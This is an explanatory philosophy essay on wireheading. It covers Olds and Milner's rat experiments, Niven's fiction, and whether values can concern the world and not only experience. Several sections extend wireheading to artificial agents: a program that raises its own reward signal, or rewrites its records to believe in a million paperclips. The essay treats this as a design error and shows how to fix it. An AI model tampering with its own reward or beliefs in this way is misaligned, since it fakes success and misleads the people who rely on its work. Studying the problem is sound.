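# Wireheading and value: can valuing experience be separated from valuing states of the world?

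## What wireheading is, and the question it raises about values

Wireheading is the direct stimulation of the parts of a brain that normally respond to success, so that an animal or person gets the reward without the food, company or achievement that would ordinarily bring it. The word comes from science fiction, which took the idea from experiments on rats in the 1950s. Philosophers and researchers on artificial agents have since extended it to any agent that gets the internal signal of success without succeeding. Wireheading separates the experience of getting what one wants from actually getting it. The two nearly always occur together in ordinary life, so people seldom have to say which one they wanted.

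### Olds and Milner's rats

The experiments began in 1953 with a misplaced electrode. James Olds, a psychologist new to brain research, and Peter Milner, a graduate student, were putting electrodes into rats at McGill University in Montreal, aiming at the midbrain reticular formation, a region that helps control sleep. Olds had little practice at the surgery, and according to Norgren's *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015), the electrode in his first rat ended up well forward of its target. The rat died before they finished testing it and they could not recover the brain, so nobody knows the exact site. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, an x-ray suggested a spot in or near the septal area, which lies in the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus.

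This rat kept going back to the corner where it had received a shock. Olds described what followed in a 1956 magazine article, excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. He and Milner first took the behaviour for curiosity, but then found they could steer the rat to almost any spot by giving it a small shock whenever it stepped that way. After the rat had gone 24 hours without food, they put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms, and stimulated it halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point and stopped there every time, never going on to the food.

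Olds and Milner then let the animals switch on the current themselves, and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). They used fifteen male rats, in groups with electrodes in different places. For three hours a day, pressing a lever sent current into the rat's brain, and for the next half hour the lever did nothing. The experimenters divided each session into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). The four rats with septal electrodes responded in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals while the lever worked and in 6 to 21 per cent while it did not (SimpleStudy, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*). A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of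 the brain, hardly pressed in either condition. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, a relay station for hearing, did not press at all while the current was on but pressed in 21 to 31 per cent of intervals once it was off, presumably because stimulation there was unpleasant. The study used few animals, and only one at several of the sites, so it gave only a rough initial picture of how the effect varied across the brain.

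Percentages of intervals don't measure how fast the rats pressed. The often-repeated figures of thousands of presses an hour come from a later review, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). A rat whose pedal delivered nothing stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. When the electrode was rewarding, the rate depended heavily on its site. Rats pressed about 200 times an hour for stimulation at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times in the posterior hypothalamus, and as many as 7,000 times in one part of the midbrain.

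Olds considered whether the rats pressed the lever out of some compulsion that came from sitting in a small box, rather than to get the current. Two further tests count against this. In one, hungry rats learned a maze for the current almost as fast as others learned it for food. They also improved from one day to the next, although they had received no current before the first run of each day. In the other, a rat could reach the next lever only by crossing a grid that gave its feet an increasingly painful shock. Well-fed rats bore far more pain for the current than rats that had gone a day without food bore for a meal.

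Popular accounts often describe more extreme behavior. According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, some of the rats pressed the lever until they died of hunger or thirst. Olds's own review, by contrast, describes a rat with a hypothalamic electrode that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats starved in other experiments, where food and brain stimulation were available together for only a limited time each day and the rats passed up the food. Rats also become satiated with stimulation in some brain areas, including the septal area, where the effect was first found. An animal that pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours.

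Olds thought that the current excited cells that normally carry the effects of food and sex. If he was right, pressing the lever gave the rat those effects without the usual earlier steps, such as finding food and eating it. Whether the rat enjoyed it is harder to say, because Olds and Milner measured how hard an animal will work. As Norgren points out, psychologists of the time used "reinforcement" and "reward" as synonyms and took reward to mean pleasure. The phrase "pleasure centre" therefore reflects their vocabulary as much as the data.

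### Niven's wireheads

The name comes from the American science fiction writer Larry Niven. In his 1969 novella now known as *Death by Ecstasy*, and in later stories set in the same universe, a "wirehead" is a person with an implant called a droud, which feeds current to the brain's pleasure centres. Using the droud is the most addictive habit known in the stories, and wireheads usually die of self-neglect. The hero of one of the novels is a former wirehead trying to stay off the current. Niven also invented the tasp, a device that stimulates another person's pleasure centre from a distance. His characters consider it a violation to use the tasp on someone without consent.

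Unlike the rats, Niven's wirehead knows what the droud does and what life was like without it, so a reader can ask whether he has got what he wanted. Surgeons put comparable electrodes into a few human patients, but most of the argument about wireheading has relied on imagined cases like Niven's.

### The vocabulary of the debate

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red or have a toothache. A percept is the information an agent receives through its senses, whether or not the agent feels anything. A smoke detector takes in information about the air, but few people suppose that it smells the smoke. Some people who write about wireheading use the two words interchangeably. This is often harmless when the agent is human, because most of what a person notices also feels like something, but not when the agent might feel nothing.

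A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Suppose a woman's sister is ill. She might give 10 to the outcome in which her sister recovers and she hears of it, 8 to the outcome in which her sister recovers but the news never reaches her, and 2 to the outcome in which her sister stays ill but a forged letter convinces her otherwise. How much she values an outcome can differ from how happy it makes her. She is happier with the forged letter than with no news, but she ranks it lower. No real person's preferences are this orderly. People's preferences change on reflection and are often circular, so a trader could lead someone through a series of swaps that each look like an improvement but together leave them poorer. The utility function is an idealisation that lets us say exactly what someone's values depend on.

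A terminal value is something an agent values for its own sake, not for what it leads to. The woman needs no further reason to want her sister to be well, whereas most people want money for what it buys. Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. For a hedonist, a friendship is worth having because of the enjoyment it brings and the loneliness it prevents.

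With these terms it is possible to draw the line between values that concern experience and values that concern the world. Write *q(w)* for everything the agent experiences in a world *w*, and *U(w)* for the number that the agent's utility function gives to that world. An agent has qualia-only values if *U(w)* can be worked out from *q(w)* alone, which means that

*q(w₁) = q(w₂)* implies *U(w₁) = U(w₂)*.

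If value depends only on experience, two worlds that feel the same to the agent from beginning to end are equally good. This is true even though the agent's feelings have causes in the world. Similarly, the price of a taxi ride may depend only on the distance, even though the distance depends on where the passenger lives.

An agent's values are world-directed if it can value one world more than another even when its experiences in both are the same. The woman's values are world-directed if she would still rank her sister's real recovery above a forgery that felt no different to her. Values are mixed if they give weight both to the agent's experiences and to facts beyond them. Hers are mixed if she also gives some weight to the experience of hearing the news.

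Hedonists can fall on either side of this distinction. A hedonist who cares only about his own pleasure has qualia-only values, but one who cares about everybody's pleasure does not, because a stranger's toothache can make the world worse by his standards even if he never feels it or hears of it. Someone could also have qualia-only values without being a hedonist, for instance if they valued having strange and vivid experiences, pleasant or not.

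### Three things people call wireheading

People debating wireheading online often talk past each other because they define the word differently. One definition is having, or choosing to have, a utility function that depends only on one's qualia. Critics say this is a category error, because wireheading is something an agent does and a utility function is not an action. They offer two other definitions. The first is acting directly on the machinery that implements one's values to satisfy it trivially, for example by injecting a feeling instead of bringing about whatever normally produces it. The second is broader and covers any change to one's values that makes them trivial to satisfy.

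A person can easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. A traveller might care only about how her days feel. She climbs mountains for the exhilaration and keeps up friendships for the warmth, and she would be content with perfect illusions of both, but nobody can supply them. Because she values only qualia, she has been a wirehead all her life under the definition in terms of qualia. Yet she has never tampered with her brain or changed her values, and those values are hard to satisfy, since mountains are difficult to climb and friends move away.

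Suppose a father whose daughter is missing at sea has an electrode in his brain. One night he switches it on, acting directly on the machinery that produces his feelings, and feels the relief he would feel if the coastguard called to say she was safe. He still wants his daughter to be alive. He would give up the relief at once for her rescue, and in the morning he goes back to the harbour. His values have not changed, and they are not limited to qualia.

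People can alter their values without using an electrode or feeling any pleasure. Imagine a failed violinist who talks himself out of every ambition and into a single wish, that there be at least one pebble on some beach somewhere. His values are now about as easy to satisfy as values can be. They are also world-directed, because if the last pebble on earth dissolved without his knowledge, things would have gone badly by his standards even though he felt no difference.

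Niven's wirehead fits all three descriptions, which is probably why one word came to be used for them all. The droud acts directly on his brain, the habit crowds out his other wants, and the desire that remains is for a feeling, which the droud satisfies. Olds's rats fit less completely. They clearly acted on the machinery, but some pressed the lever for an hour a day for months, which they could not have done without eating, so the current had not displaced every other want. The pressing alone does not show whether the rats valued a feeling, or felt anything.

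Which objections apply depends on the definition. A common objection is that people who wirehead lose nearly everything they now care about. That is true of the violinist, at least when he begins to change his own mind, but the traveller never cared about anything she could lose this way. Whose standards determine whether such a loss is bad is a separate dispute. The clearest usage reserves "wireheading" for direct action, the sense closest to the rat experiments and Niven's fiction, and uses "qualia-only values" or "altered values" for the other senses.

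The direct-action sense of wireheading must be extended to cover signals that nobody feels. AISafety.info gives the example of an imaginary counter in an agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. If something turns the counter up directly, the agent is satisfied but no closer to its goals. The example doesn't require the counter to feel like anything. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, similarly extends the rat's situation to artificial agents. Just as the rat presses a bar to send current to its reward centre, a program that learns by collecting numerical rewards uses a device to raise the reward it observes. In this extended sense, wireheading is getting the inner signal or feeling that normally marks success by acting on the signal or feeling itself.

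Nearly everybody cares to some extent how life feels from the inside. Does somebody who cares about nothing else differ from other people only in degree, or has something of a different kind gone wrong? What does it mean to value one's own qualia, given that they are closely connected to beliefs about the world and to the world itself? Could an agent that gave its own qualia no weight still be conscious, and could it have fun?

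## What it means to value qualia

A single formula captures qualia-only values. There is some function *f* such that, for every world *w*,

*U(w) = f(q(w))*.

This is equivalent to the earlier condition that worlds with the same experiences get the same number. If that condition holds, *f* can give each possible stream of experience the number shared by all the worlds that contain it. Conversely, if such an *f* exists, the same experiences cannot produce two different numbers.

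A world here means a complete history, because a snapshot of the end would miss some of what people value. A couple may value bringing up a child, for example, and not just having a grown child. Likewise, *q(w)* is everything the agent experiences, in order. Someone who would rather have a bad childhood and a happy old age than the reverse can still have qualia-only values, even if both lives contain the same amount of pleasure.

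As with the taxi fare, it doesn't matter what the experiences themselves depend on. If sunshine cheers up a man who values only qualia, he values the sunshine for its effect on his mood, and a lamp that cheered him up as much would be just as good.

The definition is only useful, though, if experiences can fail to match the facts. Suppose people felt respected exactly when their friends respected them. Then a utility function that counted respect and one that counted the feeling of respect would have equal values in every world, and nobody could tell from a person's choices which of the two she had. Telling them apart requires cases where someone doesn't notice that her friends respect her, or feels respected when they don't.

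### Four worlds

Suppose Nora's friends either respect her or despise her, and she feels either respected or despised. This gives four possible worlds. In true respect, they respect her and she feels it. In missed respect, they respect her, but a false rumour has convinced her that they don't. In faked respect, they despise her but hide it perfectly. In open contempt, they despise her and she feels it. Assume that her whole life feels exactly the same to her in true respect as in faked respect, and exactly the same in missed respect as in open contempt. The table shows how much each world is worth under four sets of values she might have.

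| World | Qualia-only | Respect only | Mixed | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True respect | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Missed respect | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Faked respect | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Open contempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Someone who values only qualia must rank true respect equal to faked respect, and missed respect equal to open contempt, because the two cases in each pair feel the same. They need not prefer feeling respected. If Nora enjoyed feeling despised, the tens and zeros in the qualia-only column would swap places, but the ties would remain.

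If Nora cares only whether her friends respect her, her values are purely world-directed. She must rank a world where they respect her and she feels respected equally with one where they respect her but she doesn't realize it, because her own feelings don't count.

The mixed column gives 6 points for being respected and 4 for feeling respected. Mixed values don't require any two worlds to tie, though missed respect and faked respect would tie if each part counted for 5 points. With 4 points for being respected and 6 for feeling it, Nora would choose faked respect over missed respect, as she would if she had qualia-only values. So a person who prefers a pleasant illusion to an unpleasant misunderstanding may still care about the truth. Comparing true respect with faked respect shows whether she does, because true respect scores higher if being respected counts for even a tenth of a point.

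The last column comes from a distinction that Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, draws between two ways something beyond experience might matter to a life. Facts might matter in themselves, or it might matter that the person knows them. Hawkins imagines four otherwise identical lives in which a woman's desire is either satisfied or frustrated, and she either knows this or never finds out. If only satisfying desires counts, the two lives in which she gets what she wanted are equally good, whether or not she knows. If only knowledge counts, the two lives in which she knows are equally good, although in one of them she knows that she failed. Hawkins chose these extremes to make the difference clear, and allows that a plausible theory might count both.

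Nora does as well by the knowledge standard when her friends openly despise her as when they truly respect her, because she is right about them in both cases. These values are odd, but someone who held them would still prefer true respect to faked respect, so she would not value only qualia. Knowing something depends on both the facts and what goes on in one's mind, so someone who wants to know the truth wants more than an experience, even if she would never notice the difference between knowing it and only seeming to.

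### Experiences are part of the world

Valuing experience is a way of valuing the world rather than an alternative to it, because experiences happen in the world. If Nora values feeling respected, she values a state of the world in which she feels respected. This is true whether her feelings are processes in her brain or something non-physical, since "the world" here includes everything that happens.

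Sets of values differ in how much of the world counts, and which part. Any utility function groups together the worlds to which it assigns the same number. Nora's qualia-only values sort the four worlds into two groups, and so do her respect-only values, though the groups are different. Her mixed values assign each of the four worlds a different number.

People who value only qualia ignore most of the world, but so can people with other values. The violinist who wanted nothing except a pebble on a beach ignored nearly everything, including his own feelings. Qualia-only values are unusual because only the agent's own experience counts. An agent may be able to change that experience by acting on itself, without changing the rest of the world.

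### One's own experience and other people's

Someone who cares only about everyone's experiences, such as a hedonist who counts strangers' pain, has values of the form *U(w) = f(q₁(w), q₂(w), …, qₙ(w))*, with one term for each being that has experiences. These values lead to different choices than qualia-only values do, although both refer only to experience.

Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, gives an example of a utility function that a parent might have in a species where parenting matters. It adds the parent's own happiness to half the happiness of each of two children. If the parent's happiness is 6 and each child's is 8, the total is 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. If the younger child's happiness is really 2, but she hides it so well that the parent feels no different, the total is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11. Every term in the sum is somebody's happiness, but the parent's values are not qualia-only,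 because the total can fall without any change in what the parent feels.

In a longer version of the formula, Tomasik gives a brother a weight of 0.5, a spouse 0.3 and a best friend 0.1, with the spouse and the friend counting only as long as they reciprocate. The more people the formula includes, the less an electrode in the parent's own head can raise the total, but electrodes in the whole family's heads would raise it a great deal. Caring about other people's pleasure is therefore a reason not to stimulate only oneself, but it is not on its own an objection to stimulating everybody.

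Caring about everyone's happiness is also different from caring whether one's friends are sincere. If Nora's friends greatly enjoy secretly despising her, total happiness may be higher when they fake respect for her than when they really respect her. Nora's wish for real respect concerns what her friends think of her, which need not correspond to how pleasant they find thinking it.

### Percepts, beliefs and reward numbers

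An agent might value things inside it other than qualia, such as its percepts, its beliefs or some number that a mechanism in it computes. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

Suppose that the same sights and sounds reach Nora in two worlds, but in one of them an illness has flattened her moods. If she valued only percepts, she would be indifferent between the two worlds, but if she valued only qualia, she would probably want to be well. An agent that feels nothing can still value its percepts and work hard to change them. But its *q(w)* is empty in every world, so qualia-only values would give every world the same number, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one world to another.

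Beliefs differ from feelings too. In a dreamless sleep, Nora still believes that her friends respect her, though she feels nothing. On an anxious day, she may feel despised without believing that she is. A pill that installed the belief that she was respected but left her feelings unchanged would give her what she wanted if she valued only the belief, but not if she valued only the feeling.

Two worlds could contain the same experiences but different beliefs, at least for a while, because brains take in information that never reaches awareness, and a blow to the head can erase a belief while its owner is unconscious. Some people reply that the distinction between valuing beliefs and valuing qualia makes no practical difference, because beliefs derive from qualia and from the outside information that qualia carry. They would be right only if one could work out a person's beliefs from her stream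 of experience alone. Any values that depended only on her beliefs would then depend only on her experience, and the definition would count them as qualia-only.

A reward number differs from both a feeling and a utility function. The programs that Hibbard compared with Olds's rats learn from a numerical reward that they observe but need not feel. Hibbard also points out that other artificial agents have no reward signal. Such an agent can still have a utility function, because the function only describes how the agent ranks outcomes and need not correspond to any quantity it receives.

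The word "utility" makes it easy to confuse utility with happiness. According to *How understanding valence could help make future AIs*, an essay on valence (the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience), utility functions are abstract descriptions of goals, whereas happiness seems to be a property of conscious states that probably depends on the fine details of how a system is built. So if Nora prefers worlds with higher utility, it doesn't follow that she is seeking a feeling called utility. The claim that everyone must ultimately be seeking some feeling needs a separate argument.

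### What philosophers call these views

Philosophers usually discuss experience as part of well-being, which is how good a life is for the person living it, but what a person values is a different subject. A mother might think that her well-being depends only on how her life feels to her, and still give up much of that well-being so that her son can have a better life after she dies. Her values are directed at the world even though her theory of well-being counts only her experiences.

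Hawkins uses "experientialism" for any theory on which only experiences have value in themselves for the person who has them. Other philosophers call such views mental state theories, although that name could also cover theories that value beliefs that are not experienced. Hedonism is the best-known form of experientialism. Hawkins repeats the philosopher James Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who in his last illness chose to think in torment rather than take drugs that would dull his mind. If that was the better choice for Freud, pleasure is not all that counts. An experientialist who is not a hedonist can accept this, because thinking clearly is also an experience.

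Everyday talk of happiness obscures the difference between a feeling and a good life. In *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, Theunissen (2023) recalls a fortune cookie with the message that all happiness is in the mind. The message is trivial if happiness means a state of mind, as people now tend to assume. But if happiness means a life that goes well, the message is a substantive claim that many philosophers deny.

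Griffin also introduced the phrase "experience requirement", which philosophers now use in more than one way. Some use it to mean that a good life requires good experiences. Hawkins recommends a reading closer to Griffin's own usage, that nothing can make a life better or worse for someone unless it enters her experience.

L. W. Sumner's theory, on which well-being is authentic happiness, satisfies only the weaker of these. A person is happy if she judges her life to be good and feels good, but her happiness counts in full only if it doesn't rest on false information or on values that are not her own. Suppose Nora's happiness depends on her friends. In the world of faked respect, she is worse off than she thinks because her happiness rests on a falsehood. In the world of missed respect, she is unhappy, and respect she doesn't know about does not make up for it. So on Sumner's theory, people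 can be worse off than they think but never better off. Sumner says he is building the experience requirement back in, yet on his theory something Nora never experiences can make her life worse.

The word "experientialist" has the same ambiguity. Mackenzie, in *Experientialist Theories of Well-Being*, applies it to any view on which experience is necessary for well-being. That would include Sumner's view, which Hawkins's definition excludes.

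Even the stronger reading does not imply the formula for qualia-only values. Hawkins describes, but does not defend, a view on which facts are good or bad for a person in themselves, but only if she knows about them. On that view, true respect might be worth 10 to Nora and open contempt −10, while missed respect and faked respect would both be worth 0 because she doesn't know what her friends think in either case. Nothing affects her without her knowledge, but true respect is better for her than faked respect, which feels exactly the same. Some philosophers state the requirement more strictly, so that two lives can differ in well-being only if they differ in how they feel. This stricter requirement is the formula for qualia-only values, with well-being in place of *U*.

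### When experience depends on its objects

The example of the four worlds assumes that true respect and faked respect can feel exactly the same. Some theories of consciousness limit how much the world can change without changing experience. In *The real trouble with phenomenal externalism*, Pautz (2014) describes philosophers turning towards externalism, the view that colours, sounds and other sensible qualities are out in the world and that the brain's function is to reveal them to us. Most scientists still locate these qualities in the head, and Pautz offers empirical evidence for their view. If externalism is right, two people with exactly similar brains may have different experiences because their surroundings or histories differ.

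McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, explains the philosopher Fred Dretske's version. A fuel gauge represents the level of fuel because people built it to indicate that level. Dretske thinks that a natural system can acquire a similar function without a designer. This happens when a state of the system indicates a property of its surroundings, the information is useful and available to guide what the system does next, and evolution favours the system for that reason. Learning can also establish such functions. Dretske holds that conscious experience is one kind of natural representation, so a brain assembled by chance this morning, even one exactly like Nora's, would have no experiences, because it would have no history to give its states a function. Michael Tye's theory relies instead on what a state would reliably respond to under the best conditions.

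Under these theories, *q(w)* also has to record the agent's experiencing of a quality such as red, and not just the quality, to keep the definition as intended. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness*, Dretske and Tye use the phrase "what it is like" for the quality itself, such as the red that someone experiences, while others use it for what it is like to experience that quality. If red is a property of tomatoes, a person could value there being red things that nobody ever sees, which would be a world-directed value.

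The example of Nora still works fairly well despite all this. She has the same evolutionary past and sees the same smiles on the same faces whether her friends' respect is real or faked. An externalist can therefore agree that her experiences are the same in both cases, unless she can see respect itself in a friend's face, as some people think we can see anger.

More elaborate illusions are harder to match to ordinary experience. Hawkins imagines twin girls, Molly and Polly. Molly has a long and happy life in the ordinary world, while scientists take Polly at birth and connect her to a machine that gives her the same experiences, moment for moment. On Dretske's theory, it isn't obvious that a machine could do this. Polly has inherited a human visual system, so she may well experience colours as Molly does. But anything her brain learned to indicate, it learned from the machine rather than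 from mountains and faces, so some of her experiences might differ from Molly's, although neither twin could ever notice.

Naive realists go further and hold that when someone sees a tree, the tree itself is part of the experience. Polly has never seen a tree, so on this view she does not have the experiences that Molly has, however similar things seem to her. A naive realist with qualia-only values could therefore prefer Molly's life to a perfect fake of it, for its experiences alone.

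An extreme enough externalism would make the definition trivial. If any change anywhere in the world altered the agent's experiences, no two worlds would share the same *q(w)*. The agent's experiences would then determine the whole state of the world, so every utility function would count as qualia-only, even one that depended only on pebbles. Dretske's theory and naive realism are much less extreme. Under both, many things can change without changing what Nora experiences, such as what her friends say after she leaves the room.

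One might try to avoid the problem by requiring a person to value two worlds equally only when each is indistinguishable to her from exactly the same other worlds. Requiring equal value whenever she cannot tell the two worlds apart would be too strong, because small differences add up. She may be unable to tell each shade in a long row of paint samples from the next, although the first is plainly red and the last plainly orange. If each pair of neighbours had to have equal value, red and orange would have to have equal value too, even for someone who loves red.

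The philosophers Horgan and Tienson reject externalism and argue that what an experience is like does not depend on anything outside the head, except perhaps causally. If they are right, an electrode that put Nora's brain through exactly the states it goes through in the world of true respect would give her everything she could want if she valued only qualia. If Dretske or the naive realists are right, the electrode might reproduce every state of her brain and still leave out some of the experience.

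## The argument that only experience can be valued

Three of the four sets of values in Nora's table depend on what her friends really think of her. Some people argue that nobody can have such values, because a person can only choose with her own mind. If they are right, everybody has qualia-only values, and a wirehead has just found a quicker way to get what everyone wants.

De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, sets out the argument in order to refute it. He calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals that a mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is his example, while the number of living humans is a quantity that someone could value without its being perception-determined. The argument that all values must be perception-determined has three steps:

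1. The state of my mind screens off the state of the outside world from my decisions.
2. My utility function must therefore rank states of my mind, not states of the world.
3. So when I choose between outcomes, I can compare only the experiences I expect to have.

"Screening off" is a term from probability theory. If *M* is the state of someone's mind, *W* the state of the world outside it and *D* her decision, then *M* screens off *W* from *D* when

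*P(D | M, W) = P(D | M)*.

Learning about *W* would not help someone who already knew everything about *M* to predict the decision. This seems true of people. Nora accepts the same invitations whether her friends' respect is real or faked, because her mind is in the same state in both cases. The world can affect her decision only by first affecting her mind.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. If Nora cared only about being respected, she would still decide with her mind, and the world would still affect her decision only through the state of her mind. The first step is true of people whether or not they value only qualia, so it can't show that valuing anything else is impossible.

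The argument would also rule out caring about my own future experience. Tomorrow's toothache is not part of my mind today, so it can affect what I do today only through my present expectation of it. A stranger's toothache can affect what I do in the same way. If screening off prevented me from caring about the stranger's toothache, it would also prevent me from caring about the one I will have tomorrow.

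### Imagined futures

De Blanc explains the mistake with two diagrams of a person choosing between plans. She imagines the futures that each plan might lead to, gives each future a number, and averages the numbers according to how likely the futures are. For a plan *a*, the result is its expected utility:

*EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · U(w)*.

All of this happens in her present mind, which de Blanc draws as a large box. Inside it are the futures she imagines, each containing a small box for her future mind. If she values pleasure minus pain, she scores each future by what is in its small box. But she could score the futures by anything in them, such as how many people have ice cream cones, and her choices would be just as consistent. People who accept the argument have confused the large box with the small ones.

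Suppose a ferry is sinking, and its engineer can either stay below to run the pumps or leave in the last boat. If she stays, there is a 90 per cent chance that all forty passengers will reach land, but she will drown before anyone knows whether they will. If she leaves, she will survive, but the passengers' chance falls to 20 per cent. If she values only the number of survivors, staying is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 and leaving is worth 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 9, so she stays.

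If she stays, the passengers may live or drown, but her own experiences will be the same either way. A utility function that counted only her pleasure and pain would have to assign both outcomes the same value. Hers assigns 40 if they live and 0 if they drown. Although she calculates these values in her head, they depend on what happens to people she will never see again.

One reader of de Blanc's post objected that an agent has access only to its sense data. Even if it cares about the world, it has to reconstruct the world from its perceptions, so any utility function over the world that it can calculate is really a function of its perceptions. A similar argument is that a brain's values can depend only on qualia and what the brain computes from them. This ignores information that the brain takes in unconsciously, but including it would not change the argument much.

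Both versions conflate an estimate of value with the value itself. Suppose real respect is worth 10 to Nora and nothing else matters to her. Her evidence makes her 90 per cent sure that her friends respect her, so she estimates the value of her situation at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Her evidence and estimate are the same whether the respect is real or faked, but the actual value is 10 if it is real and 0 if it is faked. The objector is right that her estimates can't differ unless her evidence does. But she could still refuse an offer to replace her friends with convincing actors, because she can foresee that her later estimate would be wrong.

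### A million imaginary paperclips

A program designed to make paperclips illustrates this without the complication of feelings. Suppose 1,000 paperclips exist. The program can run its factory for a day and make 200 more, or it can rewrite its own records so that it believes there are a million.

| Option | Paperclips the program now predicts | Paperclips it will later believe in |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1,200 | 1,200 |
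| Rewrite the records | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the program chooses the option with the most predicted paperclips, it runs the factory. It makes the prediction using its present model of the world, in which changing a record doesn't make a paperclip. The program can correctly predict that rewriting the records would later make it believe there were a million paperclips, without counting this as a reason to rewrite them.

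JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, describes how a programmer could mistakenly make an agent maximise its perception of utility. The programmer writes a function that calculates how good the world is, given what the agent currently knows, and tells the agent to choose whichever action will make this function return the highest number afterwards. Such an agent prefers a false belief worth 1,000,000 to a real improvement worth 1,200, and ends up with a world worth 1,000. The programmer can fix this by having the agent predict the result of each action and use the function to evaluate those results before it acts.

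If *V(w)* is the number that the agent will calculate after its action has led to world *w*, the faulty program maximises the expected perception of utility:

*EPU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · V(w)*.

The two rules usually recommend the same action. Suppose the factory has an even chance of making 400 paperclips or jamming and making none. The program expects 1,200 paperclips in total. If it counts them afterwards, its estimate will become either 1,400 or 1,000, and the average of these is 1,200. If it never counts them, its estimate will stay at 1,200. As long as the agent learns accurately, its present estimate equals the average of its possible later estimates. The rules conflict only when an action would corrupt the agent's beliefs or, as JGWeissman adds, change the function that calculates utility.

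Hibbard, who studies the same problem in formal agents that can delude themselves, also applies this reasoning to himself. He says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he values his health and his wife now, and his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing them.

The paperclip example shows that an agent can value something outside itself, but not that people do. A simpler program might repeat whatever had raised an internal counter, and would rewrite its records if it discovered how. Some defenders of wireheading think that human brains are more like this simpler program. People understand the difference between paperclips and the belief that there are paperclips, but this doesn't show that they care which they get, because people can tell many things apart without preferring one.

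Some of de Blanc's readers thought he had claimed too much. One pointed out that a utility function could coherently count only the paperclips an agent sees, so he had not refuted perception-determined utility. Another called the post a non sequitur, arguing that he couldn't settle what a utility function can rank by noting that a state of the universe is more general than a state of mind. Somebody replied that de Blanc was attacking only the inference from "we evaluate things with our minds" to "we can care only about our minds." He does refute that inference, but his critics are right that an agent could still value only qualia. Others complained that he had confused how people do choose with how an agent could or should choose, and his diagram alone doesn't show what people actually value.

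### Psychological egoism

Philosophers had long debated a similar claim about people. In *Psychological Egoism*, Feinberg (1978) defines psychological egoism as the view that people can ultimately desire only their own self-interest. On this view, they may want others to be happy, but only as a means to their own happiness. The most common form holds that people ultimately desire only to have pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones. If that were true, everyone would have qualia-only values.

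One argument for egoism is that I always act on my own desires, so I am always seeking something for myself. Feinberg replies that this confuses where a desire comes from with what it is a desire for. All my desires are mine, including any desire I have for someone else to be well. De Blanc draws the same distinction with the large and small boxes.

Egoists also say that people usually feel pleased when they get what they want. Feinberg replies that this is often false, since getting what one wanted can be a disappointment. He adds that even if it were always true, it would not show that the pleasure is what people want. In an example he borrows from William James, an ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

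The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler argued that the egoists' observation counts against their own view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his objection, a person who benefits from playing hockey must already want to play it for its own sake, or she would get nothing out of it. Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln, which he thinks may be apocryphal. Lincoln was arguing in a coach that all good deeds are selfish when he saw some piglets drowning, and he got out to save them. He said he had done it for his own peace of mind, because he would have worried all day about the suffering sow. Feinberg asks why saving the piglets would have brought Lincoln peace of mind if he hadn't cared about them.

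Butler's objection is not conclusive. A car alarm can disturb someone's peace of mind even if they don't care about the car. If the sow's squealing disturbed Lincoln in the same way, he could have wanted only to end his own distress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* observes that the story shows how many subtle replies an egoist can make. Many pleasures also don't require an earlier desire. A baby can enjoy the first sweet thing it tastes, and a droud would presumably work on someone who had never wanted anything.

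Egoists can also accept that people want to play hockey for its own sake and say that getting what one wants for oneself is part of one's welfare. This may defend egoism, but it does not defend the view that only experience can be valued, because someone who wants to play hockey does not get what she wants by dreaming that she plays.

Feinberg distinguishes pleasant sensations, such as the feel of a hot bath, from the satisfaction of getting what one wanted. He thinks it plainly false that people want only pleasant sensations. Christian martyrs walked out to face lions, and Russian soldiers at Stalingrad set themselves on fire and threw themselves at German tanks. If people instead want only satisfaction, he asks which desire they want satisfied. If it is their desire for satisfaction, the same question arises again, endlessly. An egoist can stop the regress by treating satisfaction as a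 feeling people might want, like warmth. But the martyrs and soldiers are then evidence against this version too, unless they expected to feel extraordinarily satisfied.

Feinberg also imagines a man named Jones who wants only to be happy and doesn't care about music, sport, conversation, the countryside or other people. Feinberg concludes that Jones can never be happy, and that happy people must therefore want things besides happiness. The argument is convincing about ordinary life, where most happiness comes from activities and people one cares about. It doesn't apply to an electrode, which might make Jones feel happy even though he lacks these interests.

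### Dying for others

An egoist can say that the ferry engineer stays at the pumps because she expects great satisfaction in her last moments. If leaving would give her thirty more years at 100 units of pleasure a year, that satisfaction would have to exceed 3,000 units. De Blanc suspects that brains can't register so much joy at once, but admits he has no good reference for this.

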